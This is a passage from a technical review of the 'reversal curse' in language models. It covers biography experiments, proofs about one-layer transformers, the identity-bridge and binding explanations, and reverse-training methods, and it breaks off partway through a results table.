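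Accuracy was close to zero on all ten versions. Neither schedule nor any combination of rewording and shuffling helped. The result was the same for three network designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral), for models 5.5 times as large, and for datasets of up to five million people.

For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the second sentence, the third sentence, or the end of each biography. A biography might begin "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and give Anya's name only afterwards. These models were more accurate, but the question was no longer a reverse question for them, because the attributes had also come before the name in training.

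In one of the failed datasets, every sentence began with the person's full name, and the sentences were shuffled. Anya's name therefore often appeared again after her birth date, but reverse accuracy was still near zero, probably because the model could predict the repeated name by copying it from the previous sentence, without using the birth date. Only the first mention of a name forces a model to work out who the text is about, so the facts have to come before that mention. An article that repeats its subject's name after every fact may therefore teach those facts in only one direction.

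### Order inside a single fact

Direction also matters within an answer. The biographies give dates in month-day-year order, and a model that can state Anya's full birth date may fail when asked only for the year. This is a forward question, but in training the model always predicted the year after reading the month and day.

The chain rule shows why this is inconsistent. If $n$ is the name, $d$ the month and day, and $y$ the year, then

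$$p(y \mid n) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid n)\, p(y \mid n, d)$$

If the model assigns a probability close to 1 to October 2 after the name, and to 1996 after the name and October 2, the sum is also close to 1. Anyone who accepts those two probabilities should therefore be nearly certain of the year. The model can produce the year by writing "October 2" first, but it can't reliably produce it directly after the name.

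The same effect appears with employers and their cities. In one dataset, the employer always came before the city. A model trained on it was nearly perfect when asked for Anya's employer and then its city, but much worse when asked for the city first. A model trained on shuffled sentences could answer in either order.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

Yes/no questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" give the name first, so direction should not be a problem. The models Allen-Zhu and Li used could also already give almost everyone's birth month. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned these models on the questions for some of the people and tested them on others.

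After training on 10,000 people, the GPT-2 model answered 75.9% of the questions correctly; guessing would give 50%. In principle, a dozen examples are enough to learn which months are even. When the model wrote the month first, as in "October. Yes", it scored 94.2%. The table compares the two ways of answering on this and other questions. For the questions about majors, each of the 100 subjects had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99.

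| Question | People in training | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than someone else? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Studied a luckier major than someone else? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

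The 94.2% is very close to the score expected if recalling the month were the only difficulty. The model wrote the correct month for 91.0% of people, and guessing on the rest would bring the total to 95.5%. By the same arithmetic, a model would score 75.9% if it used the month for about half the people and guessed for the other half.

After training on biographies of 50,000 people, the model could give the exact luckiness score of a person's major 91.7% of the time without first writing the major. When asked for the remainder after dividing that score by five, it was right only 31.6% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Each major has its own score, so the model can treat the score as another name for the major. To give the remainder, it has to work something out from the major, and it mostly fails unless the major is already written out.

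Two obvious remedies did little to help a model judge whether a person was born in an even month. Allen-Zhu and Li first taught the model to answer ordinary questions about birth dates and other attributes, but this raised its accuracy only from 75.9% to 76.4%. Adding training examples with the month written out raised it to 80.3% when the model had to answer without writing out the month first.

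More training does help, however, so the inability is not complete. A Llama model of the same size reached 86.3% on the even-month question after training on 10,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li write that ranking 100 majors barely beats guessing even with 2.5 million training samples, but their table for a larger Mistral model gives 69.7%. Only the question of how much luckier one major is than another stayed near chance. Still, people who ask a model to check a claim usually haven't trained it on thousands of similar questions.

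A model judging whether a statement is true faces another obstacle besides direction. The question "Is it true that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*?" supplies the name, but a model that has to begin its answer with "yes" or "no" must recall her film and compare it with the title before writing anything. The biography experiments suggest that this can fail even when the model has stored the fact in the right direction. This evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments simply asked the model to confirm a fact, and matching two titles may be easier than deciding whether October is an even month.

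The two obstacles also need different remedies. A model that can't use Daphne's film without writing it down can write it down first and then compare. On a reverse question, the model lacks the name itself, so it has nothing to write down unless it can recall the name some other way.

### GPT-4 in 2023, and a way round through verse numbers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested OpenAI's models for the same weaknesses between June and September 2023. They treat these tests only as illustrations, since they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They gave GPT-4 sentences from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after. It got the next sentence right 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%.

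Few people could recite the preceding sentence either, so they also used 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms and asked for one missing character. They estimated that a person with a middle-school education should be able to supply the first character more than 80% of the time. GPT-4 had great difficulty doing this.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether GPT-4 could compare the birth dates of 4,779 people from Wikipedia. It could give the dates themselves 99% of the time. When it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950. For those born between 1900 and 1910 it scored 52.3%, slightly below the 54.5% expected from guessing. They suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer relevant examples for the shorter period. But the shorter period is also harder because the birth dates are closer together. When they are further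 apart, a model can often tell who was born first from the era each person lived in, without using exact dates.

The Bible was an exception. GPT-4 could often find the verse before a given one by breaking the backward task into forward questions. In its written steps, it gave the number of the verse, for example 9:5, subtracted one to get 9:4, and recited that verse. Bibles and websites print the number sometimes before a verse and sometimes after it, so the model had learned to go from text to number as well as from number to text.

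Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents before training. This would help only if the numbers appeared both before and after the text, and it can't help with documents a model has already learned. They also suggest letting the model look things up, rewriting documents so that they also state facts in reverse, and training on reversed text.

### Whether the limitation is fundamental

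Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period." They call this a fundamental limitation and attribute it to left-to-right training. Later work supports the finding under the conditions they tested, but not their full claim about its cause.

The closest replication is *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, which also trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people. The models learned from other families that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations. For the test families, they read only sentences such as "A is the father of B". In the best setups, they could then answer "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy, although no sentence had called B a son. Accuracy was far lower when the question gave B and asked for A.

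Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found a partial exception in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made a small Qwen model memorise invented facts in which a meaningless symbol stood for a relation such as "mother", then trained it on the reverse relation for some of these facts. Its accuracy on reverse questions about mothers rose from 0 to 26%, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the ability extended to facts whose reverse it had not been trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li had also trained on reverse questions for some people, without success, so memorising the facts thoroughly first may help. But Wu and colleagues used only 100 facts per relation, so their model had far fewer names to choose from than a model trained on 100,000 biographies.

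In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) pose a stronger challenge by asking whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are bound to fail at reversal. They represented each name and relation as a single symbol with its own learned vector. The training data gave facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about another group in only one. They then tested the second group's facts in the missing direction.

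Standard transformers succeeded, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the size of the network and the dataset. This measure gives each question a score of 1 if the correct answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The results are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report the best test result from any point in a very long training run. But they are still far from zero, even though the models predicted the second entity from what came before it, so left-to-right prediction can't be the whole explanation of the reversal curse.

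Wang and Sun suspect that the trouble begins when a model has to assemble entities from ordinary names. One problem, they suggest, is the split between lower and upper layers that Grosse and colleagues had also pointed to. The other is interference between people whose names overlap. Let $a$ and $b$ be the network's vectors for two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the patterns of activity that produce them. If both people appear in the same training step, the change in $a$ is approximately

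$$\Delta a = -\eta\, \lVert \alpha \rVert^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\, (\alpha^{\top}\beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first term moves $a$ in the direction that reduces the loss. The second moves $a$ in the direction that $b$ should move to reduce the loss, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns, $\alpha^{\top}\beta$. So if two people have similar names, learning about one can disturb what the network stores about the other.

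Wang and Sun gave entities two-part names and built a model that predicts an entity's internal vector instead of its name. This model could learn reversal, but it did worse as more entities shared parts of their names. Ten entities shared each part by default. In the biographies, about 250 people share each first name, so interference from shared names could be much worse there. This is only a conjecture, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not vary how much the names overlapped.

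The claim is also weaker for current models when they reason in writing before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that this reasoning improved GPT-5's score by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. However, the questions were about facts from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 had probably read many of those facts in both orders. The biographies were designed to rule that out.

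### Whether a model must write the fact first

The yes/no results have exceptions too. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers on facts about 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between some of them. They continued training long after the models had memorised the data. Eventually the models could compare entities correctly without writing out intermediate steps, even using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

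The same approach worked less well for chaining facts, as when a model has to find the birth year of Barack's wife. After about fifty times as much training as memorisation had taken, the models could chain facts that they had already used in other chains, but never facts they had seen only on their own. Wang and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that a comparison retrieves both facts at the same time, in the lower layers. In a chain, the network has to retrieve the second fact later, in the upper layers, and it had stored facts there only if training had required them there. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that very long training does not necessarily produce a general method of this kind.

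Models in ordinary use still have this difficulty. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their written reasoning turned off. They could chain two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time, even though they could recall each fact separately. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the models chained up to three with at least 94% accuracy.

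Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, pretrained models of up to eight billion parameters on web text filtered for quality and reworded by language models. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, named one of the first three who was born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, which required combining two statements, the best models were right about half the time, compared with one third for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because the skill can be hard to teach afterwards.

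## What gradient descent stores in a one-layer transformer, and whether the reverse can be inferred

The biography experiments show that models fail at reverse questions, but not which weights cause the failure. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a one-layer network, a mathematician can work out how each change affects each fact. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* and proved that training on "A → B" leaves the network at chance on the reverse question. A 2026 proof shows the opposite for a slightly different one-layer network, provided the training text also contains statements that carry no information, such as "the name of Alice is Alice".

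### Training on Alice leaves Bob's scores alone

The sentences in the 2024 proof have three tokens: an entity, an arrow and another entity. "A → B" could mean that Alice's husband is Bob, and "B ← A" that Bob's wife is Alice. Some pairs appear in training in both orders, which provides evidence that the two arrows are inverses. The other pairs appear in only one order, and the model is tested on the missing one.

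Under Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, the model's predictions depend on a table of scores. The table has a column for every token the model can read and a row for every token it can predict. Write $Y(A \to x)$ for the score that reading A gives to token $x$. The model turns the scores in A's column into probabilities:

$$p(x \mid A) = \frac{e^{Y(A \to x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{Y(A \to x')}}$$

All scores start at zero, so every token is equally likely. One training step on "A → B", with step size $\eta$, then changes A's column as follows:

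$$\Delta Y(A \to B) = \eta\,\bigl(1 - p(B \mid A)\bigr), \qquad \Delta Y(A \to x) = -\eta\, p(x \mid A) \ \text{ for } x \neq B$$

The score for B rises, the other scores in A's column fall, and no other column changes. Suppose there are four tokens, all scores start at zero, and the step size is 1. After one step, Alice's column has 0.75 for Bob and −0.25 for the other three tokens, which raises the probability of Bob after Alice from 0.25 to about 0.48. Bob's column is still all zeros, so the probability of Alice after Bob is still 0.25.

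More training steps bring the forward probability close to 1, but only a sentence that begins with Bob can change Bob's column. By the theorem, if the training text has no such sentence, the probability of Alice after Bob stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary. Training on one order of a fact raises only one of its two scores, $Y(A \to B)$ or $Y(B \to A)$. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry.

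They proved a similar result for an even simpler model in which each token has a fixed random vector. Random vectors with many components are only nearly perpendicular, so a training step on Alice changes Bob's scores a little. The proof shows that with enough components this change is too small to matter, and the reverse loss stays high however low the training loss falls.

To see whether deeper networks behave the same way, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 pairs, 140 of them in both orders and 60 in one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it had not seen, it did no better than a uniform guess among 800 tokens. The scores that should stay at zero under the theory stayed close to zero. The failure also appeared with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names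 of up to three tokens.

The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Training on "A → B" and "B → C" raises C's score in B's column but not in A's, so the model can't get from A to C without writing B first. In the experiments, the model could skip this step only when the three entities shared a number in their names, as in A7, B7 and C7, presumably by matching the numbers.

A loss that raised both scores at once would avoid the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained with it on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

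Their proof depends on two simplifications. The last token of the prompt has no direct influence on the one-layer model's prediction, and the prompt has only two tokens, as in "Bob ←". Bob alone therefore determines the answer. A model like this can't learn that one arrow undoes the other, no matter how many pairs it sees in both orders.

The proof also treats each score as a separate number that training can adjust independently. In a real transformer, a score is the result of multiplying several matrices, and a change to one matrix can affect many scores at once. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but found the resulting connection between the two directions to be weak. (Jeon and colleagues use a similar table for masked models, where hiding the first name in "A is B" trains the score from B to A.)

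### What changes when the table is a product of two matrices

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Its value matrix processes what the layer reads, and its output matrix turns the result into the layer's output. Theorists often replace the two with their product, because a single matrix can represent exactly the same tables. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this replacement changes what the network learns.

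Many different tables fit the same training data. After a network gets every training example right, gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights and moves towards a table that fits the data with small weights. "Small" means different things in the two versions. If a score $w$ is itself a weight, its size is measured by $w^2$. If $w$ is the product of two weights $o$ and $v$, its size is measured by $(o^2 + v^2)/2$, whose lowest possible value is $|w|$.

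For a whole table, the single-matrix version minimises the sum of the squared entries. The two-matrix version minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. These measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up the table. If every column repeats the same pattern, only one singular value is above zero.

Minimizing a sum of squares sets an entry to zero if no training example depends on it, because each entry has its own term. The nuclear norm depends on all the entries together, so it can be lower when an unused entry is filled in to complete a pattern.

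Huang and colleagues tested this on 80 people, 20 cities and 20 languages, with everyone in a city speaking the same language. The training data gave every person's city but the language of only one person per city. The two-matrix and single-matrix networks both learned the training data perfectly, but only the two-matrix network correctly inferred the languages of the other 60 people.

The same tendency produces false inferences. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people, linking unrelated facts such as where someone lives and which programming language they use. The models applied these links to new people, concluding, for example, that someone called Raul codes in Java. In Llama-3-8B, the answer that followed the arbitrary link ranked second on average among ten candidates. When the link was a real one between cities and languages,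 the right answer always ranked first. A method that relies on this tendency to recover reverse facts could therefore also create false ones.

### Forward facts alone still leave a tie

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, applied the two-matrix analysis to reversal. Their one-layer network reads an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another entity. They fix the attention so that the two tokens count equally. They also set the vector for "wife" to be exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". If $W_{\text{Bob}}$ and $W_{\text{husband}}$ are the columns of the table for those two inputs, the scores for the reverse question are

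$$\text{scores}(\text{Bob, wife}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(W_{\text{Bob}} - W_{\text{husband}}\bigr)$$

Unlike the network in the 2024 proof, this one can use the relation, and it starts with the information that "wife" is the opposite of "husband". Even so, the first theorem shows that forward training is not enough to identify Bob's wife, because the best solution gives every wife in the data the same score. The solution in the theorem's proof ranks wives slightly above husbands, since the relation indicates which kind of person to name, but Bob's column contains nothing that favours Alice.

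This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. A wrong name from such a model is therefore not evidence against the claim that Alice's husband is Bob.

### How an empty statement breaks the tie

In the second theorem, the training data also includes statements that map each entity to itself, such as "the name of Alice is Alice". Ma and colleagues call these an identity bridge, a term they take from earlier work on chaining facts. The statements don't say who is married to whom, and no training example asks for anyone's wife. But a model trained with the identity bridge gives the correct wife a higher score than every other person.

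A two-by-two table shows why. This version is a simplification: it has one couple, leaves out the relations, and uses entries of exactly 1 where the real proof requires only that the right answer beat the others by a certain margin. The columns are the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows are the outputs Alice and Bob. The forward fact puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The reverse entry, in Bob's column and Alice's row, is the unknown $x$:

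$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{forward fact alone} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{with both identity statements}$$

A two-by-two table has two singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. The squared nuclear norm is therefore

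$$(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)^2 = \text{sum of squared entries} + 2\,|\text{determinant}|$$

With the forward fact alone, this is $1 + x^2 + 2|x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. With both identity entries set to 1, it is $3 + x^2 + 2|1 - x|$, which is smallest at $x = 1$. The last column of the table gives the sum of squares that a single-matrix network would minimise.

| Reverse entry $x$ | Forward fact alone | With identities | With identities, single matrix |
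|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 |

At $x = 1$, Alice's column and Bob's column are the same, so the table has only one pattern and its second singular value is zero. The table therefore gives the same scores whether the question is about Alice or Bob, and in the full model the relation determines which of them is the answer. A single-matrix network, by contrast, leaves the reverse entry at zero even with the identity statements.

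Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer network on ten pairs to check the theory. Its ranking of the reverse answers barely changed when it was trained on forward facts alone. When the training data also included the identity statements, it answered every reverse question correctly, and the trained weights had the form the theorems predict.

The proof describes the best solution to a minimisation problem and assumes there is only one, but gradient descent is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes bring no improvement. The proof also assumes that "wife" is the exact negative of "husband", which matters more. Forward training fails even with this help, which strengthens the first theorem. However, the assumption weakens the second theorem because the network doesn't have to learn that the relations are inverses.

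Ma and colleagues justify the assumption with the old finding that relations between words often correspond to fixed shifts between their vectors, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". Kim and colleagues looked for such shifts inside models that could answer reverse questions. A fixed shift worked well for husbands and wives but hardly at all for any other family relation, while the bilinear form worked for all of them. They examined the vectors of people, not of relation words, so the result is only indirect evidence that a proof based on fixed shifts may describe marriage better than other relations.

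### A test on a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model with about a billion parameters. They paired real names at random to make 100 married couples and 100 parent-child pairs. The table gives the questions for one couple.

| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, six copies | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Training | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
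| Training | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

After this training, the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly in both tasks, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

The result depended on several details. The model did less well without repeated copies of the forward fact. Reverse accuracy also varied with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. It was 12% with weight decay set to 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. This effect fits the theory, since weight decay also pushes a product of two matrices towards a small nuclear norm. But the main experiments used 0.30, the best of the seven settings compared. Ma and colleagues also kept the sentences about each couple together in the same training step, which ordinary pretraining would not do.

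The length of the names had an even larger effect. Accuracy was close to 100% when each "name" was a single-token number, such as 34. Two-token names, such as Sophia, gave the 50% result, and three-token names, such as Catalina, gave 10%.

Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that alone doesn't explain such a steep fall. If a model gets two-token names right half the time and its errors on each token are independent, it gets each token right about 71% of the time. It should then score 71% on one-token names and 35% on three-token names. But numbers differ from names in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

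Many of the errors came from copying. The sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can be completed by repeating the name that follows "wife of", and a model that learns this shortcut will complete "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". Within a few training steps, the model made this error almost every time. The rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues describe the shortcut as hard to eliminate and blame it for the gap between 50% and a perfect score.

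### Whether the bridge sentence supplies the reverse relation

The theory uses the plain statement "the name of Alice is Alice", but with this statement the pretrained model never learned to answer the reverse questions. It copied the name from the question about 60% of the time. The method worked only when Ma and colleagues replaced the statement with "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice".

They justify the new wording by proving that, in their one-layer network, the reversal task is equivalent to the kind of inference in the experiment with cities and languages. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are two subjects that share a property, the name Bob. The training text also gives "Alice's husband" a second property, a wife named Alice. A network that has linked the two properties will infer that Bob's wife is Alice, just as it infers that a second person from Paris speaks French.

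The sentence supplies the relation without stating whom Alice married. It contains the word "wife", shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and makes Alice the answer to a question about somebody's wife. But it never mentions Bob, and it would be equally true if Alice had married someone else. Anyone who also reads that the name of Alice's husband is Bob can get the reverse fact by substituting one phrase for another.

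Training on the sentence also teaches the model to predict the first entity, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. When the model trains only on forward facts, Alice is never the answer. But making Alice an answer can't be sufficient, because training on "the name of Alice is Alice" also does this.

The experiment shows that a left-to-right model can combine a forward fact with a separate statement about the inverse relation to answer a question it has never seen in that order. This is more than Zhu and colleagues' theorem allows for, but the experiment does not show that a language model can work out from forward facts alone that a relation has an inverse.

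Every couple in the experiment had its own bridge sentence, so the results don't show whether the model learned a general rule about husbands and wives. Leaving out the sentence for some couples and testing the model on them would show this. It would also show whether the method is useful in practice, because someone who can write a bridge sentence for every fact in a training set could almost as easily write the fact in reverse.

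### One person, two representations

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Wang and Sun look for the cause of the reversal curse in how a network represents people and things. They connect it to the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience and psychology about how a brain or a network combines scattered information into a single concept. Someone who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and then about the centre of the French Revolution understands that both are Paris, but a network may build a separate representation of the city each time.

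For reversal, the two representations are of the same person in different roles. The lower layers represent Bob as the subject of a question, and the upper layers represent him as the answer. Wang and Sun call the failure to connect the two "inconsistency" and the interference between people with overlapping names "entanglement".

Standard transformers could learn reversal when each entity was a single symbol, but failed to when Wang and Sun gave the entities two-part names. Accuracy on the missing direction was then 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth or whether it used the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

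Their alternative network predicts concepts instead of words. Its lower part, the recognition module, turns a name into a single vector. Its upper part, the semantic module, takes the vectors for a subject and a relation and predicts the answer's vector. Training rewards a prediction for being closer to the right answer's vector than to those of other entities in the same training step. The recognition module produces the vectors for both subjects and answers, so the network has to use the same representation of Bob whether he is the subject or the answer.

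Deeper versions of this network did worse at reversal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network with one layer in each module scored 0.86, and one with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic layers scored 0.23. Wang and Sun expected this decline, since interference should build up from layer to layer. When twenty entities shared each part of a name, instead of ten, some of the deeper networks scored almost zero.

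Making the network wider helped only a little. Replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer, which in effect gives each name separate storage, helped much more. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because a module with two wide ordinary layers did worse with nearly the same number of parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million).

The memory layer, which removes entanglement, made no difference to a standard transformer that predicts words. This suggests that entanglement is not the whole problem. Wang and Sun conclude that inconsistency is the main obstacle, and that entanglement matters once a network has overcome inconsistency.

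They also tested what a model could do with reversible facts. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a network should be able to store that Z equals 8. To do this in its weights, it has to go from the value 8 to Z and then store the fact from Z to 8, which is a reversal. The concept-level network with a memory layer learned such deductions, while standard transformers failed. On larger puzzles with up to about 6,500 facts, it also outperformed two 2025-era models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given all the facts in the prompt, though there were only twenty puzzles of each size.

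Wang and Sun acknowledge that these designs are far from a general solution. They had to tell the network where the concepts were in each sentence. The memory layer's design also assumes that every name refers to exactly one thing, so it would hinder the network when two names refer to the same person.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

The two explanations overlap, although they use different terms. In Zhu and colleagues' table, Bob has a column as an input and a row as an output, and training on "Alice → Bob" changes the score in his row but nothing in his column. This is a simple case of one person having two unconnected representations. An identity statement connects them because the same person is both the question and the answer. Similarly, Wang and Sun note that when engineers add a new token to a model's vocabulary, the model often needs special training data to connect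 the token as an input with the same token as an output.

This may also explain why "the name of Alice is Alice" worked in the one-layer network but not in Llama. The one-layer network cannot copy a name from the prompt, so it has to store the connection in its weights, while a pretrained model can copy the name without storing the connection.

The explanations differ most clearly when each entity is a single token. If Zhu and colleagues' theorem described real transformers, training a model on some pairs in both orders would not help it reverse the others. On Wang and Sun's account it should help, because the model doesn't have to assemble a concept from the several tokens of a name. Each group got the result its own theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer network stayed at chance, while Wang and Sun's networks had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.82 and 0.96, even with a single layer.

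The amount of training may account for the difference. Zhu and colleagues' network went through its 340 training sentences 3,000 times, or about a million examples. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps with at least 512 examples in each, or more than 1.5 billion examples. They also used far more entities and a strong weight decay of 0.25, close to the value that worked best in the identity-bridge experiment. So the theorem probably describes the early part of training better than what very long training can achieve. This is a conjecture, because the two set-ups differ in several ways. Each group did vary the number of entities alone and got the same kind of result at every size, but Zhu and colleagues' largest set was smaller than Wang and Sun's smallest.

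Wang and Sun predict that accuracy on names of several tokens falls as more people share each part of a name. The only change in length they tested was from single symbols to two-part names, where standard transformers stopped learning reversal. The nuclear-norm theory treats each entity as one token, so it makes no prediction about overlap or length. The drop from one-token to two-token names in Ma and colleagues' experiment therefore favours the binding account, and Ma and colleagues note the similarity. Neither account specifically predicts the further drop at three tokens. The nuclear-norm theory correctly predicts that identity statements and the right amount of weight decay help.

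An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping every name at two tokens and varying only how many people share each token. If interference between names is the main obstacle, the identity bridge should work almost perfectly when no two people share a token and get steadily worse as the overlap grows. If accuracy stays near 50% at every level of overlap, the copying shortcut is the more likely cause of the remaining errors.

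## Models trained on text from right to left

A model trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" never has to predict Alice after reading about Bob. Training it on the same sentence backwards would make it do so. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this reverse training in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). A program makes a reversed copy of every text, and an ordinary left-to-right model trains on the copies and originals mixed together. The copies are like a second language, which the model can tell apart from normal English by its syntax. The method helps only if what the model learns from the backward copies carries over to questions in normal English.

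### Keeping names intact

The table shows three ways to reverse a sentence about Tom Cruise and his mother. The slashes stand for a special token that separates segments.

| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Cruise was born in New York and his mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary was mother his and York New in born was Cruise |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Mary Lee Pfeiffer was mother his and New York in born was Cruise |
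| Random-segment reversal | his mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer / York and / born in New / Cruise was |

In every reversed version, "Cruise" comes after his mother's name, so training now raises the probability of the son's name given the mother's. But word reversal also turns her name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Entity-preserving reversal avoids this by first running a name detector, then keeping the words of each name in their normal order. Random-segment reversal, which needs no detector, cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to a set maximum, and reverses their order. The cuts change each time the text appears in training, so a name split once (here, New York) will often stay whole the next time.

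Golovneva and colleagues trained small models on 10,000 pairs of invented entities. Half the pairs appeared in both orders and half in only one, and the researchers tested the models on the missing order. The models scored 0% after ordinary training. With word reversal, they scored 95.8% on two-word names, but 16.9% on three-word names and 2.0% on five-word names. They scored 100% at every name length with entity-preserving reversal, and also with random-segment reversal when the maximum segment was at least as long as the names.

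This is likely because word reversal teaches the model facts about a backward name, which it then has to match to the normal one. Wang and Sun describe a similar problem, in which a network has two unconnected representations of the same person.

### What reverse training recovers

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on text about invented celebrities, similar to the text Berglund and colleagues used. The table gives its accuracy on reverse questions. Its accuracy on forward questions hardly changed.

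| Fine-tuning | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal fails on descriptions because it keeps names whole but breaks up everything else. Longer segments work better for the same reason. In a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, raising the maximum segment length from 5 tokens to 25 raised the score on descriptions from 10.7% to 70.7%.

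Pretraining on a large amount of reversed text does not seem to teach a model to reverse new facts by itself. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, then fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities in the usual left-to-right order. It scored 0.0% on names and 0.3% on descriptions. The test is imperfect because most of the pretraining text had gone through word reversal, the weaker method. But the result suggests that reverse training teaches a model the reverse of only the texts it reads backwards, and that each new fact needs its own reversed copy.

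A model trained on reversed text can also fail to recall a name from a single attribute. After training on biographies of 100,000 invented people with entity-preserving reversal, a model could name the person 99.0% of the time from all six attributes and 87.8% of the time from three, but never from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, so the model ties it to the combination. These scores also depended on mixing questions with the biographies from the start of training; when the questions came afterwards, accuracy with three attributes fell to 23.9%.

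The same model could give the full name but almost never the surname alone (0.3%). It had to write the first name before it could produce the surname, just as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to write the month and day before the year. A model trained with word reversal, which puts the surname first, scored 99.3% on surnames and 0.0% on full names.

### Real parents, and the cost

To test recall of facts about real people, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained several 1.4-billion-parameter models and asked them about celebrities and their parents. They trained the reverse-trained models on one trillion tokens in both directions, which takes as much computing as training on two trillion tokens in one direction. They also trained two ordinary models, one on two trillion tokens to match that computing and one on the same one trillion tokens with half the computing. They counted a question as answered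 correctly if any of ten attempts contained the right name.

| Pretraining | Child, given the parent | Parent, given the child | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same computing | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary, same text | 3.2% | 2.7% | 47.5% |
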